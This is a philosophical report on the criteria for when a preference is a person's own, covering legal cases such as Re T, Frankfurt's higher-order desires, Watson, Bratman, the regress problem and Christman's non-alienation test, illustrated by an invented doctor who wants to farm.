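# Criteria for When a Preference Is a Person's Own

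## Why it matters whether a preference is one's own

A person has personal autonomy when she governs what she wants and does. Lawyers, doctors and philosophers appeal to autonomy to explain why other people must respect an adult's wishes about her own life, even wishes they think are mistaken. This explanation applies only if the wishes are really hers. If a hypnotist implanted a wish, or a patient voices one only to placate a relative at the bedside, others seem to have much less reason to go along with it. Philosophers mostly agree about such extreme examples but not about what the examples have in common, so they disagree about the many wishes formed under ordinary influence.

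For Immanuel Kant, autonomy meant giving oneself the moral law, and a person who merely followed her inclinations did not have it. In the newer debate, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces to work by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin in the 1970s, autonomy does not require this. Frankfurt and Dworkin asked which decisions deserve protection from interference, and answered that they are roughly those rooted in the person's own values and commitments. On this view, someone can govern herself while wanting something trivial or bad.

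Whether a preference is a person's own matters because it affects the preference's authority. A preference has authority when others have a reason to respect or serve it because it is that person's, whether or not it is wise.

### Authority and wisdom

*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) describes two hospital patients who illustrate the last clause of that definition. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits, but refuses it because he does not think it is worth the risk. His doctor may argue with him, but she may not operate. Carl needs the same tube and refuses just as firmly, but he is confused about where he is, does not understand the risks and benefits, and holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. The person who decides for Carl might still decide against the operation, perhaps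 because forcing surgery on a terrified man would hurt him more than the tube would help.

So both men may get their way, and "he doesn't want it" could explain the outcome in both cases. Groll argues that this explanation means something different in each. Carl's refusal is one factor in a judgement about what is good for him, and its weight depends on how much it bears on his good. Bob's refusal works like an order. Its force doesn't depend on how much good comes of following it, and it is meant to exclude Bob's good from the doctor's deliberation. Groll contrasts this with authority about facts. It makes no sense to tell someone, "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it," but it does make sense to say, "I know no good will come of what you demand, but your demanding it gives me a reason to do it."

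Bob's preference has full authority, but a preference can have authority without having that much. In *Respect for what?*, Grill distinguishes care, which is directed at a person's wellbeing, from respect, which is directed at her will. To respect a preference, on this view, is to take oneself to have some reason to satisfy it, and a better reason can outweigh that one. This weaker notion of authority is more useful here because many of the disputed preferences are requests for help rather than refusals, and nobody has to grant every request.

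English law similarly separates a person's authority to decide from the wisdom of the decision. In the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson held that an adult of sound mind may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Under the later *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone is unable to decide. The philosophical idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, who thought a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is better than the alternatives on other grounds.

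In practice, the separation is less clear. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, notes that capacity under the 2005 Act includes the ability to weigh relevant information, and that a judge found a woman with anorexia unable to refuse treatment because her fear of gaining weight overpowered every other thought. Pugh sees a tension with Lord Donaldson's rule, but no contradiction. Lord Donaldson allowed that a strange choice could be decisive when there were other grounds for doubting the patient's capacity. A foolish preference can therefore have authority, but it also prompts people to look for a defect in the person who holds it.

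### What depends on it

Protection from paternalism, roughly interference with someone for her own good, is the most familiar thing that depends on authority. Groll thinks paternalism need not go against a person's will, though people usually picture it that way. In Groll's example, Sabina secretly pays down her friend Ernest's debts. It has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might do this, so he has no wish for her to override, yet she surely treats him paternalistically. Likewise, someone who shapes what another person comes to want need never act against that person's will. Authority would give no protection against such influence if it protected people only from having their existing wishes thwarted.

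Valid consent also depends on whether a preference is one's own. Without the patient's consent, an operation would be an assault. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, explains this power of consent by the value of autonomy, since people could hardly direct their own lives if their consent made no difference to what others were allowed to do to them. But Enoch insists that everyone should start out suspicious of consent. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber, even enthusiastically, has not made the robber its owner. Oppressed people sometimes consent to the arrangements that oppress them, and their consent may show only how deep the oppression goes.

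*Re T* involved a suspicion of this kind. Miss T, aged about twenty and 34 weeks pregnant, was in hospital with severe pneumonia after a road accident. Her mother was a committed Jehovah's Witness. Miss T was not, but she still held some of the beliefs. Twice, just after being alone with her mother, she said unprompted that she did not want a blood transfusion. After a Caesarean section she became critically ill and could no longer say what she wanted. The trial judge found that she had been competent and that her mother's pressure, though real, had not made her decision less voluntary. He allowed the transfusion because staff had misinformed her about the alternatives and she had not meant her refusal to cover such an emergency. The Court of Appeal upheld the result, but Lord Donaldson thought there was ample evidence to find that the mother's influence had invalidated the refusal.

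He also said that persuasion, however strong, is acceptable as long as the patient's decision remains independent. In future, doctors must find out whether the patient means what she says, or is saying it "for a quiet life", to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think for herself. Two experienced judges reached different views of the mother's role from much the same evidence, which suggests how hard the question is even with witnesses in court.

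Whether a preference is a person's own may also affect whether others should help satisfy it. In *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, Valdman (2007) argues that a state owes its citizens some help in satisfying their autonomous preferences, as part of respecting them as persons, and that whatever makes a preference autonomous also makes it worthy of respect. Anyone who acts on another's behalf, whether a secretary, a carer or a piece of software, faces a smaller version of this issue in deciding what to serve. Grill notes that a person may choose one thing while preferring another, and may hold false beliefs without which she would prefer some third thing. Mill's traveller, for example, chooses to cross an unsafe bridge but does not want to fall into the river. Grill argues that choices and preferences both deserve respect, and that informed and coherent preferences deserve more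 of it. An assistant following that advice would still need to know whether an informed and coherent preference was the person's own.

### Conditions on the person and on the preference

Philosophers commonly divide the requirements for autonomy into two groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls competency conditions and authenticity conditions. Competence covers capacities such as rational thought and self-control, as well as freedom from debilitating illness and systematic self-deception. Authenticity concerns a person's relation to her desires, often her capacity to reflect on and endorse them. Carl fails on competence. Pugh's character Jane, a drug addict, understands her situation but seems to fail on authenticity. She knows that her habit will destroy her career and her marriage, both of which she values, yet she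 goes on taking drugs. Each time, she feels that the act does not reflect what she really wants.

Some philosophers do not accept that authenticity needs conditions of its own. They equate autonomy with a set of competences, and on their view a person who deliberates well enough does not also have to identify with the result.

Medical ethics has tried to use a simpler test. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed what Pugh calls the standard view, that a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influences. Pugh objects that the last condition is just a list of influences, such as coercion, manipulation and addiction, with no explanation of why they belong on it. The objection seems right, because love can also leave a person with no real alternative, yet few people would say that a mother who could not bring herself to abandon her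 child had lost her autonomy. A criterion for when a preference is one's own would have to explain how love differs from the influences on the list.

It also matters whether the question is about a person or about one of her preferences. Philosophers use "global autonomy" for a person's whole condition or way of living, and "local autonomy" for her relation to a particular desire or decision. A smoker may run her life very well but be helpless about cigarettes. Valdman describes the reverse case, a prisoner chained to a dungeon wall. The prisoner's motives may have developed in the right way, fit his character and respond to reasons, but he is still not a good example of an autonomous person. Valdman concludes that most current theories work better as accounts of autonomous preferences than of autonomous persons. Gerald Dworkin rejected the idea of local autonomy because he found it odd that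 someone could switch in and out of autonomy over a short time. Pugh does not find this odd, since a doctor may explain one procedure properly and the next one badly, and the patient's two consents will then differ in how autonomous they are. A preference's authority usually depends on local autonomy, though some criteria assess that by looking at traits of the person as a whole.

Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible and independent enough to speak for oneself. Ideal autonomy is the goal of a life as authentic and as free of distorting influence as possible, which perhaps nobody reaches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any account of basic autonomy should count most adults as autonomous, leaving aside those with debilitating disorders or in oppressive conditions, because legal responsibility, political equality and much else depend on that status.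 Pugh describes two possible errors in setting the standard. If it is too strict, people lose the say over their own lives when they ought to have it, and if it is too lax, others don't interfere with a harmful decision because they wrongly believe it is autonomous. An author who confuses basic autonomy with the ideal will set too strict a standard without noticing, since almost any real preference falls short of the ideal.

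The criteria divide into two sorts. A procedural criterion concerns how a person formed or holds a preference, whatever its content. A substantive criterion also sets a standard of value for the preference's content, the person's regard for herself or her social position (writers differ over how much the word "substantive" should cover). Pugh prefers procedural criteria for Mill's reason, that a person who acts on her own view of what is good seems to be governing herself even when her view is wrong. Defenders of substantive criteria reply that a view instilled in her by oppressive norms may not be her own, however sincerely she holds it.

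"One's own" has had two meanings so far in this report, and it will keep both for now. It can mean that a desire really belongs to the person or that she is in control of it, and one may be true without the other.

### Nadia

An invented case will help compare the criteria. Nadia, a hospital doctor, has come to want to leave medicine and farm. The wish formed over a year of weekly talks with an adviser. She endorses it, can give sensible reasons for it, and feels no unease about it. Who or what the adviser is, and what the adviser wanted, can stay open for now.

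Nadia's case is very different from Carl's and Jane's, and quite different from Miss T's. Lord Donaldson's question suits a patient whose will gives way under pressure while she is exhausted, drugged or in pain. Nadia is rested and well, and she means what she says. If the adviser's influence is a problem, it is because it helped form the will she now expresses. It may equally be no problem, since people find out what they want by talking to others, and a year of good conversation is one of the better ways to do that. Her colleagues have to decide whether to accept her decision or keep trying to change her mind, and an assistant she asks to find her some land has to decide whether to start looking.

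What they need is a way to tell influences that undermine self-government from influences that merely feed into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) takes this to be the question that every account of autonomy tries to answer. One family of answers is of little use to them. Incompatibilists hold that nobody governs herself if causes outside her control fully determine her motives, and if everyone's motives have such causes, Nadia's wish to farm is no worse off than her colleagues' wish to stay. The other answers fall into five main positions, each with its own question about her:

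- Endorsement by higher-order desires: does Nadia want to have this wish, and does she want it to be the one that moves her to act?
- Non-alienation: if she reflected on the wish and on the year of talks that produced it, would she feel constrained by it or want to repudiate it?
- Reasons-responsiveness and the skills of self-direction: could she recognise a good reason to stay in medicine and act on it, and is she able to work out for herself what she wants?
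- Caring: do her emotions and desires centre on farming in a lasting way, so that its setbacks would hurt her and its successes please her, whether or not she has ever examined her desires?
- Substantive requirements: does she respect herself and trust her own judgement, or does something in her self-regard, her social position or the life she has chosen rule the preference out?

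## Endorsement by higher-order desires

The question of whether Nadia wants to be moved by her wish to farm comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt asked how persons differ from other creatures that have desires and make choices, and answered that persons also have desires about their desires. The essay is about personhood and free will rather than respect for other people's wishes, but philosophers soon drew from it a criterion for when a desire is someone's own.

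### Frankfurt's hierarchy

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. Frankfurt uses the term so broadly that a person can have a first-order desire without feeling anything, without knowing about it, and while wanting something else much more. He reserves the word "will" for an effective desire, one that moves, or would move, a person all the way to action. A person's will can differ from her intention, since she may firmly intend to work but go out instead because her desire to go out is stronger.

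A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he could not get it if the craving came. So someone can want to have a desire without wanting it to be his will, the desire that actually moves him to act. When he does want a particular first-order desire to be his will, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. For example, a man has a second-order volition if he wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. He can have this volition only if he already wants, at least a little, to concentrate.

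Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He calls a creature without them a "wanton". His examples are animals and very young children, though adults may act wantonly too. A wanton can be clever and can deliberate about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

Nadia's wish to farm is a first-order desire, and it becomes her will if it leads her to resign. If she is glad to have that wish, she has a second-order desire. But she endorses the wish in Frankfurt's sense only if she also wants it, rather than her remaining attachment to the hospital, to determine what she does.

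Frankfurt illustrates the scheme with three addicts who have the same physical addiction and cannot resist it. The wanton addict may want the drug and also want to refrain, but he takes no side between the two desires, so the conflict is only a matter of which is stronger. The unwilling addict has the same two desires and also a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should win. He fights the craving and loses every time. Frankfurt grants that both desires are literally the addict's. But by forming the volition, the addict makes one of them "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other, which is why it makes sense for him to complain that the force moving him is not his.

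The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. He would take the drug whether or not he wanted the craving to move him to act, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free. Scanlon says it is only a coincidence that the addict wants to act on the desire he does act on. Frankfurt still thinks the addict takes the drug freely and has made this will his own, so on his account a desire can be a person's own even if they have no control over it.

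### The case for the view

The argument relies mostly on the example of the unwilling addict. Many philosophers share the intuition that someone does not govern herself when she does something she repudiates even while doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this intuition underlies a family of theories.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, argues that a desire does not by itself give a person a reason to satisfy it. He imagines a father who loves his son and suddenly notices in himself a desire to kill him. The desire is real, and it horrifies him. Some philosophers hold that any desire gives its owner at least a weak reason to satisfy it, so the father would have a small reason to kill his son, outweighed by his other reasons. Frankfurt finds this preposterous. He thinks a desire by itself gives a person only the problem of whether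 to identify with it and give it some place among his priorities, or to refuse it any place at all.

If Frankfurt is right that the father's desire gives him no reason to act, it can hardly give other people a reason to help him just because it is his. The same reasoning applies to milder cases. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit gives her cigarettes to a friend, then asks for them back at midnight. The friend now has two conflicting requests and cannot choose between them by the strength of the desires behind them, since the midnight craving may be much stronger. It would help to know whether the smoker endorses the craving or wishes it would go away.

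These examples make it plausible that a desire loses authority when its owner repudiates it. They don't show the other half of the criterion, that endorsing a desire is enough to give it authority. The willing addict is the natural test of that half, and is a much less clear case.

### Three variants

Gerald Dworkin worried that a person's endorsement of her motives could itself be produced by other people. His 1976 account therefore required both that she identify with her motives and that this identification be independent. It is not independent if others have influenced the person so decisively that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). Dworkin later called the second condition procedural independence. It requires that a person's critical reflection be free of influences that subvert it,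 such as manipulation and deception, but allows influences that improve it, such as a good education.

By 1988 Dworkin had given up the first condition. He now thought it was enough that a person could reflect on her preferences, change them in response, and act on them. This fits his rejection of local autonomy, but it is less useful to the smoker's friend, who already knows that the smoker can reflect and needs to know which of her two requests to respect.

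Watson (1975) raises a different objection in *Free Agency*, that second-order volitions are only more desires. Adding them to a conflict increases the number of contenders without giving any of them a special position. He replaces them with values. To value something is to think it good, and people can want things that they don't think good in any way. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing to be said for doing it. Watson calls the considerations that produce a person's all-things-considered judgements about what to do her valuational system, and the considerations that actually move her to act her motivational system. He considers an action unfree when her motivational system moves her to act against those judgements.

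Watson's version also gives a more natural account of how people decide. Nadia would ordinarily ask whether farming is worth doing, not which of her desires she would like to prevail. If she concludes that it is worth doing, she will also want her desire to farm to prevail. But that second-order volition follows from her judgement about farming and gets any standing it has from that judgement.

However, a person's commitments can differ from her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Frankfurt's example of a mother who concludes that she has an overriding reason to give up her child for adoption but cannot recognise herself in doing so. If she keeps the child, she goes against her judgement, yet it would be strange to say that the wish to keep the child was not really hers. Watson himself conceded in 1987 that people sometimes fully embrace a course of action they do not judge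 best.

Michael Bratman proposes that a person identifies with a desire by deciding to treat it as a reason in deliberation and planning, and then treating it as one. His variant leaves more room for commitments that a person's values don't settle. Suppose Nadia thinks medicine and farming are about equally worthwhile. She can still commit herself to farming by giving it weight whenever she decides about her savings, her training and where to live. Bratman also wanted to account for the fact that people last through time. Plans connect a person's earlier and later decisions, so there is more reason to treat them as representing her than an attitude she has on one afternoon. But if Nadia later gave up her plan to farm, that decision might be as much her own as the plan was.

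### The regress

If Nadia's wish to farm is her own because a second-order volition supports it, something must make that volition her own too. If that takes a third-order desire, the third-order desire will need a fourth-order one, and so on without end. If the volition needs no such support, it is unclear why the wish did. Watson put the problem by asking whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions, having them but not caring which prevailed.

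Frankfurt recognized in 1971 that each higher-order desire might itself need endorsement by a still higher one. He argued that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, because she has decided that no further questions about it remain. Watson called this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher does not explain why the level at which she stopped is special.

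Frankfurt's next answer, in a 1987 essay, compared reflecting on a desire to checking a sum, as Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Someone who has added up a column of figures and checked the total could go on checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary if her results agree and she has no reason to expect another check to disagree. In the same way, a person can reasonably stop reflecting on a desire when she finds no conflict about it and expects none. Her decision at that point makes the desire fully her own. Frankfurt calls someone who is undivided in this way "wholehearted".

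The analogy explains why stopping can be sensible. But a sum has a right answer that doesn't depend on the person checking it, and agreement between checks is good evidence only if the method of checking is sound. A faulty calculator may show the same wrong total every time. If something had distorted Nadia's reflection, more reflection of the same kind would keep confirming her wish, and she would have no reason to expect a conflict. The analogy depends on the reflection being sound and her own, which is a large part of what the critics wanted explained.

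In 1992 Frankfurt revised the account again to make identification depend on satisfaction. A person identifies with a desire if she endorses it and is satisfied with the endorsement. In the definition Peeters quotes, satisfaction is "a state of the entire psychic system" that consists only in the absence of any tendency to alter its condition. Because satisfaction is not a further desire, a decision or a belief that all is well, there is nothing at the next level for the person to endorse or reject, and the series of desires ends.

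Satisfaction in this sense ends the regress, but it counts apathy as endorsement. A woman who is too depressed or exhausted to want anything different also has no tendency to change, so she counts as satisfied. Frankfurt tried to exclude her by requiring that a person's lack of interest in change result from her understanding and evaluation of her own condition. This rules her out, but a critic can ask what makes the evaluation the person's own, and the regress starts again.

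Peeters raises the related objection that having no inclination to change is too passive to fit Frankfurt's picture of persons as actively making desires their own. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, thinks the analysis fails because it rests on the person's own attitudes towards her desires.

Satisfaction, then, can explain why Nadia has nothing left to ask herself, but it seems to leave some questions unanswered. Her colleagues can still reasonably ask why her being settled should matter to them, even though she does not ask this herself.

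Others have tried to end the regress differently. Watson argues that nobody can step back from all her values at once, because she can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others. That is plausible, but it shows only that everyone must have some standpoint, not that a particular standpoint is truly hers. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* similarly objects that unless Watson can say what makes values rational, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. Laura Ekstrom appeals to higher-order desires that a person forms in trying to find out what is good, according to Whittingham's *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, which goes on to criticise all such theories. These desires have authority when they cohere with the person's other beliefs and preferences of this kind. Because these attitudes support one another, there is no top level that needs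 support from elsewhere, and together they are better evidence of a settled character than a single endorsement. However, someone could still acquire all of them through indoctrination.

Every account of self-government has to stop at some level, so the regress may not refute an account by itself. It does weaken an account when there is a particular reason to distrust the level where it stops.

### Where higher-order attitudes come from

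In 1978 Irving Thalberg questioned why a person's higher-order attitudes should be more truly hers than the desires they are about, since training and convention may have produced those attitudes too. Marilyn Friedman developed the point in 1986 with the case of a woman brought up to believe that a wife's place is in the home. The woman is restless and wants a different life, and she disapproves of herself for wanting it. In Frankfurt's scheme, her ambition has the same status as the unwilling addict's craving. Friedman thinks the woman's frustration may be a better guide to what she really wants than the principles she learned as a girl.

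Watson had already described a similar case, in which a person's upbringing has left her with an aversion to divorce although she sees no justification for staying married. He argues that this aversion is not one of her values, since it persists independently of her judgement, much as hunger does. Unlike her, Friedman's woman still believes what she learned. If asked in a calm moment what a good life was, she would describe the one she has, so by Watson's test what she learned is among her values.

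Frankfurt thinks what matters is that people take responsibility for their characters by identifying with some of their attitudes and not others, whoever or whatever produced them. He is replying to Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. In a footnote to his 1971 essay, Frankfurt applies this view to an extreme case, in which another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict. Both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for a light going on.

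This is partly right. Everybody's attitudes have causes, and a criterion that required people to have created their own attitudes would imply that nobody has a preference of their own. But the footnote is about responsibility, which differs from authority. Even if it is fair to hold the addict responsible for taking the drug, it does not follow that the person who addicted him can cite his delight as a reason to keep supplying him.

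Dworkin's procedural independence is a more direct reply, since it allows attitudes to have causes and rules out only those that subvert reflection. But it is difficult to identify those causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is very hard to distinguish reasoning that confers autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without relying on the idea of autonomy being explained. Pugh objects that the standard view in medical ethics lists controlling influences without explaining the list, and the same objection applies here. Friedman's woman may have had an ordinary upbringing for her time and place, without being hypnotised or lied to. Anyone who says that this upbringing subverted her reflection has to explain how it differed from upbringings that teach people to reflect.

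Friedman's own remedy was to stop giving the higher level special authority. In her view, a person should test her desires against her principles, and her principles against her desires and emotions, until they fit together. This seems an improvement on Frankfurt's account, because it keeps his insight that inner conflict matters but drops his assumption about which side represents the person. It helps most when the person still feels some unease. If her upbringing, or an adviser like Nadia's, has shaped both levels, there may be no conflict left for her to notice.

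### Two meanings of "identify"

People who say they identify with a desire may mean only that they acknowledge it as part of themselves, or they may mean that they approve of it. In an example of Frankfurt's that Peeters discusses, a man wants to compliment an acquaintance on a success but also has a spiteful desire to injure him. Frankfurt concludes that when the man sides with the first desire, the spite becomes external to him. Peeters objects that the spite is still the man's, whether he likes it or not. Someone might admit that he is a jealous person and hates it. He would be acknowledging the jealousy without approving of it.

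Both meanings of "identifying" cause problems for the criterion. If it means acknowledging, the unwilling addict identifies with his craving once he admits he has it, and no longer differs from the willing addict. If it means approving, the criterion may pick out the desires that fit a person's flattering picture of himself. David Velleman argued this using Freud's case of the Rat Man, a patient who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred. Velleman thought that trying to disown the hatred made the patient ill, and that Frankfurt was recommending the same thing as a cure.

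Frankfurt replied to Velleman that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person can disown a desire while fully aware of it. The distinction is fair, but Frankfurt's later lectures blur it. He compares the rejection of unacceptable desires to an immune response and says that this rejection can put up barriers of repression without the person being aware of it.

His better reply to the dilemma is that identifying with a desire means accepting it, which differs from both acknowledging it and approving of it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare report his later position that a person can identify with a desire without approving of it, and even with one she finds trivial. She consents to having the desire and to its influence on her, either gladly or, in the words of the lectures, "in weary resignation". The jealous man does not consent to the influence of his spite, however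 frankly he admits to it. People accept desires all the time without noticing, so the account no longer suggests that they must judge each of their tastes.

Counting resignation as acceptance creates a problem for authority, though. Suppose that after twenty years the unwilling addict stops fighting. His craving is as strong as before, and he still believes that the drug has ruined his life, but he has given up hope of getting free and lets the craving take its course. If this is acceptance, the craving is now authentically his, and his request for the drug has the same standing as the willing addict's, which seems wrong. *Identification and Autonomy*, a dissertation on Frankfurt, argues that his notion of identification became broader as he revised it, until it no longer distinguished the desires that are a person's own. Frankfurt himself came to put more weight on what people care about.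 A defender of acceptance could reply that the exhausted addict has not really accepted his craving, because he would be glad to lose it if someone offered him a way out. But then the test is how he would respond to such an offer, and his present attitude to the craving may not reveal that.

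## Not being alienated on hypothetical reflection

The political philosopher John Christman's test for people's traits is hypothetical, like the offer to the exhausted addict. On his account, Nadia's wish to farm is her own, even if she does not endorse it, as long as she would not feel alienated from it if she reflected on it and on how she came to have it.

Christman gave up endorsement because a trait can be a person's own even if she doesn't approve of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that others can fairly hold a person responsible for aspects of herself that she does not fully approve of, and that being imperfect does not make her less autonomous. Suppose Nadia is stubborn. She considers it a fault and has lost friends over it, but she doesn't want to be rid of it and would be surprised to hear that her stubborn decisions were not hers. If autonomy required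 approval, those decisions would not be hers. Mere acknowledgement would be too weak, so Christman wants a condition between acknowledgement and approval.

### From the process to the trait

His first version, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), made autonomy depend on whether the person went along with the way a desire developed. Under the conditions quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), she is autonomous relative to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. On this view, two people whose desires now have the same structure may differ in autonomy because of their pasts.

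Mele noticed that the rationality condition applied only to reflection on the past, and Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman also conceded that he had focused too narrowly on desires. He later extended the account to emotions, skills and other traits.

Christman made a bigger change when he began asking about the person's attitude to the trait in light of its history, rather than her attitude to the process that formed it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he points out that someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out. A pianist whose parents forced her to practise might have resisted every hour of it, yet be glad now that she plays. Because the 1991 conditions concern her attitude to the process, they seem to imply that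 her love of the piano is not her own.

A trait's history can still disqualify it as the person's own. Christman imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. She has suppressed the memory. If she would disavow her devotion on learning its cause, her autonomy is in question, however sincere she is today.

### The 2009 conditions

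Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* (2009) has the fullest version. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions, which in simpler words are these:

1. The person is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the trait. This takes social, bodily and emotional abilities as well as cognitive ones.
2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on the trait and on her other basic motives.
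3. We are to imagine that she does reflect critically on the trait, in a sustained way, over a variety of conditions, and in light of an adequate description of how she came to have it.
4. She would not then be alienated from the trait. That is, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, as organised by her continuing practical identity.
5. No reflection-distorting factors constrain the imagined reflection.

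Conditions 1 and 2 describe abilities she must actually have, while the other three describe a reflection that may never take place. A continuing practical identity is, roughly, the lasting set of values and commitments from which a person acts and makes sense of her past and future. Fitting in with this identity allows for change. Nadia could tell an acceptable story in which a doctor becomes a farmer, but perhaps not one in which she becomes an enforcer for a loan shark.

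Christman applies the conditions to "basic organizing values and commitments", so they fit Nadia's wish to change her life more closely than they fit a preference for tea over coffee.

Alienation, in the book's words, "involves feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it". It requires both a feeling and a judgement. A man who judges his love of gossip to be a vice but is comfortable with it is not alienated from it, nor is a woman who feels disgust at her ambition one morning but sees nothing wrong with it. In his earlier chapter, Christman adds that an alienated person experiences the trait as something like an external force, has weakened or conflicted motivation from it, and wants to change it or at least resist its effects.

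For Christman, a person who is alienated from a trait and cannot get rid of it is not autonomous with respect to that trait. Christman does not require people to be able to get rid of traits they are not alienated from. For example, a father who could not stop loving his children even if he tried is no less autonomous for that.

### Unexamined and disliked traits

Someone who has never reflected on a commitment can still pass or fail this test. Suppose two brothers joined the family firm without thinking about it and are equally content. If the first would not mind learning how his parents steered him, but the second would be appalled, then only the first brother's commitment is his own, although neither can tell this from how he feels now. This is why Christman thinks Gerald Dworkin's condition, which requires only the capacity to reflect, is too weak. The second brother has that capacity,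 and so does the unwilling addict, who may understand his own condition very well.

A person who dislikes a trait without disowning it meets this condition, so Nadia's stubbornness is her own. Christman thinks some inner conflict is inevitable, and that accepting it with some irony may even be healthy. A man's jealousy is his own even if he hates it, as long as he can live with it and doesn't experience it as something foreign that he cannot get rid of.

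How the test applies to people in between is less clear. Quante distinguishes simply rejecting a trait from rejecting it so violently that the person can no longer function as a unified person, and finds that Christman moves between the two. Christman does write that an alienated person cannot present even "a minimally settled sense of herself" to others. If alienation has to be that severe, the test excludes very little. The smoker who asks for her cigarettes back at midnight wants to be rid of her craving but otherwise copes well, so the craving would pass. Quante argues that if milder rejection is enough, the test becomes about as demanding as the endorsement it was meant to replace.

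The second half of this dilemma seems overstated. Quante himself lists attitudes that are neither approval nor rejection, such as judging a trait neutral or leaving the question open. Requiring endorsement excludes these attitudes, but requiring only non-alienation allows them, even if mild rejection counts as alienation. So Christman can accept the milder reading and still require less than Frankfurt does.

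Quante also objects that a negative verdict on a trait is itself an exercise of autonomy, so it cannot show that autonomy is missing. This is true of the person, since the smoker governs herself when she rejects her craving. But it doesn't follow that the craving has authority.

### Whether hypothetical reflection is enough

A reviewer of the 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the test too weak. Under it, someone who has never asked what a good life is and lives "in the deepest dogmatic slumber" can be fully autonomous, as long as she would not be alienated if she did reflect. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection.

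One objection to requiring actual reflection is that it would set the standard for basic autonomy too high, since many adults have never examined their deepest commitments. Actual reflection can also do damage. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake the relationship. A person who keeps reconsidering her commitments may weaken them in the same way.

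That is a good reason not to require constant self-examination, but it doesn't explain how reflection that never happens could amount to governing oneself. A sleeping captain is still in command if the watch would wake him when the ship left its course. Similarly, a person might control her unexamined commitments if growing unease would make her reflect on them. Christman's test doesn't require any such prompt. The revolutionary's suppressed memory might never surface, and the contented brother might never hear how his parents steered him. The test therefore seems better at showing that a commitment suits a person than that she controls it.

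The reviewer also worries that other people could run a hypothetical test in the person's place, which fits badly with Christman's view that citizens must speak for themselves. Christman answers that people's right to speak for themselves does not depend on their knowing themselves best. They keep that right even though they may often be wrong about what moves them.

### What counts as distortion

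Christman's examples of distorting factors are drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions and reach "minimally independent conclusions". He hopes to avoid the regress that troubled Frankfurt by ruling these out. But the last example is hard to apply without some view about how much independence people ought to have.

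Christman requires the imagined reflection to be undistorted, but it need not yield accurate self-knowledge. He reviews evidence from psychology that people credit themselves with their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, find flaws in unflattering evidence, and misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. If all of this counted as distortion, hardly anyone would be autonomous. The reflection therefore takes place from the person's own point of view, mistakes included.

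Quante asks whose standard governs the hypothetical reflection. If it is the person's own, someone whose upbringing shaped her thoroughly may feel no alienation even where an observer thinks she should. If it is a general standard of what a reasonable person would reject, the test is no longer connected to her particular life.

Christman's chapter suggests a possible solution, since he describes distorting factors as ones that guarantee a particular result. On this view, the upbringing of the woman in Friedman's example, who was raised to be a housewife, distorts her reflection if she would go on accepting it whatever she learned about it. This test doesn't require deciding whether staying at home is a good life.

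The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) discusses a similar idea in *On the limits of idealized values*, which examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. The idea is that a way of persuading people is suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. He objects that people become attached to their families and home towns more or less regardless of what these are like, and few would call that brainwashing. Some suspect influences may also work only because of their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether the book would show her something or merely change her, and she can't settle it by noting that she would approve afterwards.

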